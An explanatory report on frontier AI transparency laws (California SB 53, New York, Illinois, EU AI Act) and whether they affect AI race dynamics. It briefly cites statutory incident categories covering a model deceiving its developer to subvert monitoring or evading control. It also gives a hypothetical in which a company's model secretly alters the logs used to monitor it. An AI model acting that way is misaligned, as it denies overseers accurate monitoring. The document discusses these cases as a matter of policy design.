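# Mandatory AI transparency laws: what they require and whether they can change the AI race

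## What a transparency law is, and what is meant by an AI race

AI transparency laws require developers of the most advanced AI models to disclose information about those models and their safety practices. In September 2025, California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as the first American state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of such models. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws, and the European Union's AI Act contains comparable duties. All of these laws concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their day. SB 53 defines them as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it puts its heavier duties on companies with yearly revenue above $500 million.

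These laws arrived during intense competition between AI companies, and between the United States and China. Some supporters expect transparency to make that competition safer, while sceptics doubt that transparency can change it at all.

### One release under four kinds of rule

A transparency law requires a developer to tell others what it does, but does not itself set how safe a model must be. To see how this differs from other kinds of rule, suppose a company has finished training a frontier model. Its own tests show that the model gives a novice real help in making a dangerous pathogen. The company has built a filter that stops most but not all requests for such help, and it expects a rival to release a comparable model in three weeks.

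Under a transparency law the company must publish two documents. One is a safety framework, which describes how it assesses and limits severe risks. The other is a transparency report, often called a system card or model card, which accompanies the new model and summarises the tests and their results. Once both are public, the company may release the model immediately, even if it hasn't fixed the leaky filter. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company can find a substantial catastrophic risk in its own model and have no legal duty to reduce it. However, SB 53 does require a large developer to comply with its own framework, and it forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk (the text is in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The release would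 therefore be illegal if the company had promised to withhold any model with this test result, but the company chooses what to promise in its framework.

A safety standard takes that choice away. For example, SB 1047, a California bill that never became law, would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling mass casualties or comparable harm (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). The company itself would have had to decide whether its filter leaked too much, and hold the model back if so. The state's Attorney General could later have disputed that decision in court. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the model's training computation, and 30 percent for a repeat violation.

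Under a licensing system, the government, rather than the company, decides whether a model can be released. The company would have to submit its evidence and wait for a decision, whatever its rival did in the meantime. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) compares this with the approval of new drugs. It also discusses licences for development, because thieves could steal a model, or the company could use it internally, before its release. It would reserve licensing for activities where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate.

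Finally, liability for harm requires nothing of the company before it releases the model. If someone uses the model to start an outbreak, the victims sue, and the prospect of paying them gives the company a reason to fix the filter beforehand. This incentive is stronger the more of the harm the company would have to pay for, but a large enough outbreak would do more damage than the company could afford to cover.

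Actual statutes mix these types. SB 1047 combined publication duties with a safety standard, a yearly audit and damages. Disclosure can also support the other kinds of rule. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, an article on SB 53 written before it passed, points out that published safety policies may help a court decide what counts as reasonable care. SB 1047 would have made the protocols of developers with comparably powerful models legally relevant to whether a defendant had taken reasonable care.

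### Who receives the information

"Transparency" covers both public disclosure and confidential reporting to a government. Customers, journalists, researchers, legislators and rival companies can all read what a company publishes, but only officials see what it reports in confidence. SB 53 uses confidential reporting for serious incidents and for summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its models, and it exempts these reports and summaries from the state's public-records law. Officials may therefore learn things that would alarm customers or interest competitors, without either group finding out.

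An outside auditor sees the evidence behind a company's claims. SB 1047 would have given an auditor access to unredacted material each year and required the developer to publish a redacted version of the findings. Audits matter to a race because a company's unsupported claim that it is being cautious is weak evidence, which gives a rival little reason to slow down. An earlier version of SB 53 also included audits, starting in 2030, but legislators removed them before the final vote. Transformer described the enforcement that remained as more "trust" than "verify".

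### Race dynamics among companies and states

Race dynamics occur when each developer or state moves faster, or takes more risk, than it would choose alone because it expects its rivals to do so. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains how this happens among companies. Careful development takes money and time, because a company must test its systems, research their effects, and be willing to delay or abandon a product. The time matters more than the money where arriving early earns a larger share of the market or first access to scarce talent and hardware. Each company then has a reason to be less careful than it would be without competitors, even if all of them would prefer that everyone took more care. Economists call this a collective action problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that when every company cuts its safety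 work to keep up, their relative positions stay much the same, so they give up safety without gaining an advantage.

There is some behavioural evidence for the mechanism. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simulated race chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended on what the opponent had just done and on who was ahead, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Appetite for risk alone did not explain the pattern. However, a laboratory game is very different from a company with a board and a legal department, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the fair point that competition does not always reduce safety.

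Competition can even improve safety if buyers can tell safe products from unsafe ones and prefer the safe ones, Askell and colleagues note. They doubt that this works well for AI, because buyers can rarely judge how safe a complex model is. Companies also have less reason to prevent harm to people who never bought the product. A disclosure law could help with buyers' lack of information, but companies' weaker incentive to protect other people would persist even if every buyer were perfectly informed.

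When states race, the stakes are military and strategic as well as commercial. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, uses one definition for companies and "state-like actors", in which both develop and deploy AI rapidly for advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. States also face what scholars of international relations call the security dilemma. One government invests to protect itself, another sees a threat and invests in turn, and both end up less secure. The American Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, has argued for speed on the grounds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

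A law meant to improve this situation might aim to change how fast developers move, how much they spend on safety, or how much they know about one another. A change in one need not improve the others. A shortage of chips would slow every developer without making any of them more careful. A company could double its safety staff and keep its release dates. Two developers who learned that they were almost equally advanced might both speed up. A transparency law acts directly only on knowledge, and any effect on speed or spending depends on what people decide to do with that knowledge. In SB 53, the legislature declares an intent to "create more transparency" and adds that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care.

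### Whether there is a race at all

Some scholars reject the word "race". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), a paper by two American law professors, argues that a race needs a finish line and that AI competition has none. The space race had the Moon landing, but countries can keep accumulating military AI capabilities indefinitely, and the only lasting way to "win" would be to conquer or permanently disable the other side. The paper also argues that leads don't last because knowledge leaks. OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept its methods quiet. The release still showed competitors that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model of its own. On this view, when the leader speeds up, it helps its rivals speed up too. The paper makes a similar argument about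 commerce, where being first doesn't bring lasting dominance because users switch between models based on cost and convenience.

Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads last. Stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines have given their makers advantages for decades, though these advantages depend more on industrial capacity and tacit skill than on ideas that others can copy. They also discuss recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems and an early lead might compound. They doubt that it would, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. The case for a finish line depends largely on whether this forecast is right.

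Even if Arbel and Tokson are right, much of the concept survives, because the pressure to cut corners does not depend on a finish line. Askell and colleagues had already described a "perpetual R&D race", in which companies compete to stay ahead without any final goal. Their analysis applies to such a race if being first brings at least a moderate advantage, several companies are in contention, and none has an entrenched lead. Easy switching by users may even increase the pressure, since a company that falls a few months behind can lose customers as quickly as it won them. Arbel and Tokson also expect race thinking to undermine safety, and they argue that governments which believe in a race can create one. Their objection does weaken the idea of a prize so large that it justifies any risk. If leads are short, companies gain less from rushing than the rhetoric suggests, and a modest drawback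 or benefit attached to safety might be enough to change a decision.

### How transparency became the chosen instrument

Disclosure was voluntary at first. The Biden administration and the G7 got companies to commit to publishing transparency reports, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed at the 2024 Seoul summit, reinforced those commitments. Disclosure was still patchy. A 2024 index gave major developers an average of 31 percent for openness about how they reduced risks and 15 percent for openness about their models' effects in use.

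California's legislature passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. Besides the safety standard and the audits, it required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and it created a state board to oversee the field. Critics attacked its liability provisions, the shutdown requirement and the identity checks it imposed on cloud-computing customers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and so could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with the bill's author that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules with a firmer basis in evidence. He announced the same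 day that leading experts would advise the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) took no position on any particular bill and proposed an approach it called "trust but verify". It favoured trusting developers because they know the most about their own models, and verifying their claims because companies in other industries had misled the public about harms they knew of. Tobacco companies confirmed the harms of smoking in private research while paying for public statements that stressed doubt. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled future warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 percent while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

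Bommasani and colleagues argue that if companies must disclose their safety measures and outsiders verify them, any departure from best practice becomes visible and attracts scrutiny, creating a "race to the top". They reason from incentives and give no measured case from AI, and their argument assumes both disclosure and verification. Elsewhere they say that transparency alone is insufficient.

SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto. It kept the vetoed bill's disclosure requirements but not its compulsory audit. Anthropic, one of the companies it covers, supported it. Semafor's *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* reports the company's argument that the law would formalise what leading developers already did, and that without it they might put growth before safety. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) later defended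 the law with less emphasis on competition. It argues that legislators may entrench bad rules if they act early or act too late if they wait, and that a disclosure law helps them avoid this dilemma by producing evidence for whatever rules come next.

### The argument that transparency laws leave the race as it was

The sceptical case has five premises.

1. Racing follows from payoffs, that is, from what each party gains or loses by a choice, given what the others choose. Developers who cut testing may understand the danger perfectly well and still find that falling behind costs them more.
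2. Disclosure changes what people know.
3. Knowledge changes payoffs only if someone acts on it. A customer has to buy elsewhere, an insurer raise a premium, a court award damages, or a legislature pass a stricter law.
4. Few of those who could act will do so with enough force to outweigh the reward for speed.
5. The laws do not bind rival states, so the rivalry between governments would continue even if every domestic developer became more careful.

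If all five premises hold, a transparency law may still inform the public and expose a dishonest company, but it leaves the incentive to race roughly unchanged. The premise about force matters most, and it conflicts with the idea of a "race to the top". The evidence-gathering defence also conflicts with it, on a longer timescale, because a future legislature would have enough force but might never act without the record that disclosure creates. The premise about knowledge and payoffs also has a gap, because race dynamics depend on what each developer expects of its rivals, and those expectations can be wrong. A company that cuts its testing because it mistakenly believes its competitors have cut theirs might change course on learning the truth, even if no customer, court or regulator gets involved.

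## What California's law requires, duty by duty

The duties in SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, were due to begin on 1 January 2026, according to CalMatters (2025). The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), is much narrower than earlier drafts because legislators cut the bill back late in its passage to meet opponents' concerns. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the changes. Several of the duties are easier to understand when compared with the provisions they replaced.

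### Which developers the law covers

A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained a frontier model, or if it has started training one and intends to use enough computation to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. Some duties can therefore begin before the model exists. The threshold counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning and other substantial changes.

A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a rich parent company from avoiding the heavier duties by placing its AI work in a small subsidiary. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100 million.

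Every frontier developer must publish a basic report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and respect whistleblowers' rights. Only large developers must publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments, report on internal use and run an anonymous channel for staff concerns. The civil penalties also apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that releases a frontier model without the basic report breaks the law but faces no fine under SB 53.

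Computation is a rough proxy for danger, because a developer with better methods can build a capable model with less of it. Even so, SB 53 singles out the largest models, as the vetoed SB 1047 did. The legislature conceded in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, but it cannot change them itself. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General change the coverage by regulation, but legislators removed that power.

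### Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents

Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the California Legislature defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to a very large harm. The harm must either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause property losses above $1 billion, and it must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

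- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

If a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a bank, the attack falls outside the second item, however large the financial loss, because a human was supervising. Harm that builds up over thousands of small incidents doesn't count either, nor does a fall in share prices. The definition also excludes information that is already publicly available in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute.

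"Critical safety incident" is a separate term, and it determines what a developer must report. There are four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its outputs), or alters or copies them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
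- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

Only the deception category covers events that have not yet harmed anyone. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators deliberately narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft to California until it led to an injury or a catastrophe, when the report would be much less useful as a warning.

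### The safety framework

A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it prominently on its website, put it into practice and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects. It must explain how the company sets and tests for the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews those safeguards before it releases the model or uses it extensively inside the company. It must also cover the company's security for unreleased weights, its response to incidents, and the internal governance that ensures staff follow the framework. The company must explain how it uses outside evaluators, how it takes account of national and international standards, and when it updates the document. The framework must also address risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round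 the company's oversight.

The law lists the subjects developers must address but lets them decide what to say about each. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says developers must explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a developer could meet the requirement on outside evaluators by writing that it rarely uses them.

It is unclear how precise the answers must be. An earlier draft, preserved on CalMatters' page *SB 53* (2025), required a protocol describing testing procedures "in specific detail". The enacted version only requires the developer to say how it "approaches" each subject. More than a year after the signing, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still listed the level of detail among the choices California faces in implementing the law.

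The choice matters because a company must comply with its own framework. If it promises to withhold any model that scores above a set level on a given test, outsiders can see what would break the promise. A promise of "appropriate safeguards" is much harder to break. A company therefore takes on more legal risk by being specific, and a cautious lawyer might advise it to be vague. Customers or researchers could press companies to be specific, but SB 53 itself does little to reward precision.

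A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not require the change to make the framework stricter.

### The transparency report

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. A smaller developer need only give its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, the model's intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. A system card that contains all the required information satisfies the requirement.

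Because the company can publish on the day of release, outsiders have no guaranteed time to examine the report before customers start using the model. Under SB 53, a developer releases, or "deploys," a model by making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company can therefore share a model with outside testers, or use it internally indefinitely, without publishing a report.

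Developers may redact their published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could ask for that version later, but the law creates no routine check on whether a redaction was justified.

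### Reports that only officials see

Under SB 53, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that handles disasters, a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It must do this every three months, though it may choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public.

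The office must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know. This secrecy may make companies more candid, and it keeps sensitive details from attackers. It also hides how a company uses its newest models before release, when those models might be speeding up its research.

A frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. The report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. The wording is unclear on whether this notice replaces the 15-day report, so a careful company would file both.

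Members of the public can also report incidents through the same confidential portal, on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public. The office and the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. The public receives only an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information, starting in 2027.

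Under SB 53, if a federal law, regulation or guidance document sets incident-reporting requirements at least as strict as the state's, the office can designate it. A developer may then choose to follow the federal requirements instead, but it violates SB 53 if it fails to meet them.

### False statements and whistleblowers

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. Both rules exempt statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, an exception legislators added late. The exception protects a company that honestly misjudges its model on the basis of competent tests, but not one that hides a bad result.

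Outsiders would struggle to tell these two cases apart, so the law protects employees who can. A "covered employee" is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employer may not punish them for disclosing information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem, and may not use a contract to prevent the disclosure. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company is violating SB 53's disclosure rules, or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. These protections do not cover disclosures to journalists or outside researchers.

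Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The person who raised a concern receives monthly updates, and the company's officers and directors see the disclosures every quarter, except that none of them sees a disclosure that accuses them. An employee who sues over being punished for a disclosure must show that it probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and can make a losing employer pay the employee's legal fees.

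These rights are substantial, but few people have them. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. Those amendments removed protection for contractors. The definition of who is covered also excludes engineers who train models but have no responsibility for incident risk. California's general whistleblower law still protects these engineers when they report a suspected violation of law, but not when they report a serious danger that breaks no rule. Such a case could easily arise, because SB 53 does not forbid the release of a dangerous model.

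### Penalties

A large developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. Earlier versions of the bill allowed $10 million. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so a customer or competitor who notices a violation can only complain. SB 53 leaves existing legal remedies intact, so people injured by a model can still sue under ordinary liability rules.

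The maximum fine would equal 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company exactly at the $500 million threshold, and a smaller share for every large developer. For a company with $2 billion in revenue, it is 0.05 percent, or about four and a half hours of revenue. If such a company could release a model three weeks earlier by skipping a test it promised in its framework, and the early release raised revenue by 1 percent during those weeks, the company would take in about $1.15 million extra, more than the maximum fine for one violation.

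That calculation supports the sceptical premise that few penalties can outweigh the reward for speed, but it is incomplete. One episode may involve several violations, since a company that skips a promised test might also make a false statement about it, and the law doesn't specify how to count them. A public lawsuit could also cost the company more than the fine if customers left or legislators used it to justify stricter rules, though the statute doesn't control those reactions.

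### One model, from training to incident

A hypothetical company, Tamarack, illustrates how the deadlines fit together. It had $2 billion in revenue in 2026 and starts training a frontier model in January 2027. It uses the finished model internally for three months, changes its framework during that time, and then releases the model. Ten weeks later it discovers an incident.

| Event in 2027 | What Tamarack files, and by when | Who may read it |
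|---|---|---|
| January: training starts | Safety framework, on its website while it is a large developer | Anyone, except for redacted passages |
| 1 March: internal use starts | Summary of its internal-use risk assessment, to the Office of Emergency Services by 1 June | Staff of the office with a specific need to know |
| 20 May: framework changes | New framework and justification, on its website by 19 June | Anyone, except for redacted passages |
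| 1 June: release | Transparency report, on its website by the same day | Anyone, except for redacted passages |
| 10 August: staff discover an incident | Incident report, to the Office of Emergency Services by 25 August | The office, and officials who receive it from the office or the Attorney General |

From March to May, Tamarack's engineers could use the model to help build its successor. The law does not require Tamarack to tell the public that the model exists. Officials receive a summary of the company's own assessment, possibly on the last day of the three months.

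Suppose Tamarack promised in its old framework to have an outside laboratory test whether the model could help with biological weapons, and the May version gives that work to Tamarack's own staff. The transparency report must disclose how far outside evaluators took part, so a careful reader could notice on 1 June that none had. But on a literal reading of the 30-day rule, Tamarack could wait until 19 June, almost three weeks after the model went on sale, to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change.

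In August, staff find that the model has been altering the logs they use to monitor it and hiding the changes. Nobody has been hurt. The event is reportable only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, and Tamarack makes that judgement first. If it decides the event doesn't meet that test, it files nothing, and officials may never hear of the event unless an employee comes forward. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

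If Tamarack does report the incident, the Office of Emergency Services must review the report and may forward it, but SB 53 doesn't let the office order the model off the market. The public might find the incident in the annual summary for 2028, without the company's name. If Tamarack had instead lost control of the model inside a hospital's computer system, and the model had injured a patient and put others in immediate danger, the company would have had 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority.

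### What the law leaves to the developer

SB 53's requirements cover what a company publishes, reports and promises. They set no minimum level of safety, although Governor Newsom calls them "baseline requirements for deploying safe, secure, and trustworthy artificial intelligence" in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

The law gives no official the power to stop a release. Governor Newsom has since moved towards stronger controls. *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances 'Kill Switch'* (2026) reports that his order of 18 September 2026 could lead to a requirement for an emergency "kill switch". Two months later, his office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), but the announcement does not change the duties in the statute.

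SB 53 also does not require an outside audit. Legislators deleted a clause under which an independent auditor would have checked each year whether a large developer had substantially complied with its own protocol, and would have sent the Attorney General a summary within 30 days. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that without this check, enforcement has to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. All three work best when a violation leaves traces outside the company, which a skipped internal test may not do.

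California has begun to regulate AI auditors separately. Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of auditors with standards for their independence. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the registry is due by 1 January 2029, after which unregistered auditors may not conduct the audits it covers. In *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), WilmerHale expects outside assessments to become a more important part of compliance. As these accounts describe them, the laws govern who may carry out an audit but do not require a frontier developer to commission one.

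## How other jurisdictions vary the design

New York and Illinois modelled their laws on California's. All three states use the same thresholds for computation and revenue, and define catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents in nearly the same words. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes signs of a consensus that frontier developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state rules. The states differ mainly in who oversees developers, how quickly developers must report incidents, and whether an outsider checks their claims. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers to reduce the risks they find.

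New York began with a stricter law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, shows that the amendments removed a ban on large developers releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", a requirement for a yearly independent audit, and protections for employees and contractors who reported safety concerns. The original had also allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. California had made much the same retreat between SB 1047 and SB 53.

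Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with an AI transparency law and the first to require an independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union (most capable models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit in January 2028 | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
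| Threshold for the heavier duties | 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Same | Same | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Yearly audit of compliance | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; the AI Office can test models |
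| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Who has to disclose

The European threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models below it because of their capabilities, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains. The AI Act calls both groups "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It has no revenue test, so a start-up with almost no sales has the same kinds of duties as Google once it puts such a model on the European market. A developer whose model crosses the threshold may argue that it poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides whether to accept that argument.

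The Act applies to models on the European market wherever the developer is based. New York's law applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. A foreign developer that sells in either place therefore has to comply with the law there. New York's law does not cover a model that a company builds and uses only in its Californian offices.

New York also requires large developers to identify themselves. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of oversight. The statement gives the company's names, addresses and three contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, or did in the previous five years. The threshold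 for a publicly traded company is 50 percent, so most listed developers would name few owners or none. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

This resembles a licence, because operating without a current statement is illegal. However, the Act does not let officials refuse a statement on the grounds that a model is dangerous, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. Illinois copied the scheme but requires renewal every year instead of every two years. The fees may matter more than the ownership lists, because they give the regulator a budget that grows with its costs and does not depend on how much money the legislature chooses to provide.

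### What the public sees and what only officials see

California's law does not make clear how specific a safety framework must be. New York's law covers the same ten subjects but requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, while California and Illinois require it to describe how it "approaches" them. A developer that wrote only a sentence about appropriate safeguards would have more trouble defending it in New York. Nobody has yet tested the wording in court.

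New York can also settle such questions by regulation. The law creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which mainly supervises banks and insurers, and lets the office write rules to implement the Act. The office may consider new reporting or publication requirements, including information about what happened after an incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that California gave its agency no comparable power, and that the New York department has been a leading regulator of cybersecurity for almost a decade. The state could therefore demand much more disclosure without another vote in the legislature. But the additional requirements the Act mentions all concern information, so a rule setting a minimum level of safety would be hard to fit within them.

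All three states keep incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal use out of public records, but their rules differ in small, practical ways. A large developer in California can change the three-month schedule for its internal-use summaries on its own, while one in New York or Illinois needs officials to agree. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to consider whether they would benefit from negotiating less frequent summaries, which suggests that some will ask. New York's office may pass the summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General, so a worrying assessment could reach an official who can sue. The public will get only anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, in yearly reports from 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

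The European system relies much less on the public. A Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the Commission in July 2025, spells out the AI Act's general duties. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. A developer that signs the Code must give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, both its safety framework and a Model Report on each new model. The report must describe the model, the risks the developer identified, its tests and safeguards, and any outside evaluators' findings. It must also justify the decision to release the model by explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable and how much margin for error the developer left.

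The developer normally submits the report by the day of release. It has to publish only summaries of its framework and reports, and only as far as needed to assess or mitigate systemic risk. A rival or journalist may therefore learn less from the European regime than from California's, while officials learn considerably more. This difference is important to the sceptical argument because those officials have legal powers to act on the reports.

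### How fast incidents must reach the authorities

Under New York's law, the 72 hours run from when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or from when it learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has. The law does not specify which applies when they differ. Illinois uses only the second, which prevents a company from delaying its report by putting off its own determination. If Tamarack's staff had found clear evidence of the altered logs on 10 August, the company would have had to report by 13 August in Illinois and by 25 August in California. Both newer laws keep California's 24-hour notice for an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

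Speed doesn't widen the definition, however. As in California, the theft of a model's weights becomes reportable only once it has led to harm.

The European Code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, including the copying of its weights, within five days of learning of it. European officials could therefore learn of a theft before it harms anyone. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Signatories must then send further reports while the incident continues and a final one after resolving it.

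Like California, New York and Illinois let developers follow a designated federal reporting standard instead of the state's. New York requires developers that do so to send the state copies of their federal reports when they file them. In Illinois, the federal standard must also require independent audits, but complying with it can satisfy the whole state law. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) noted after New York's amendment that no such federal standard existed. The federal government could also override both states' laws. President Trump has directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that go beyond a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and Davis Wright Tremaine considers New York's and California's laws prime targets.

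### Whether anyone checks the claims

Illinois's audit requirement is the largest departure from the Californian design. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The duty to have a safety framework also starts in 2028. Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes these requirements as a second wave, coming a year after most of the law's other provisions.

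The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with technical experts in frontier-model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor but may not make the fee depend on the result. It must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of its published documents, though it can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes.

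The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the part of the law that covers frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. The report must describe any material departures and the reasons for them, assess the company's internal controls, and explain the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

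If a company skips an outside test that it promised in its framework, an auditor with access to the test records should notice, and the published report would have to describe the departure if it was material. Rivals could read the report instead of relying only on the company's word, though not before 2028. The law sets no deadline for finishing the first audit.

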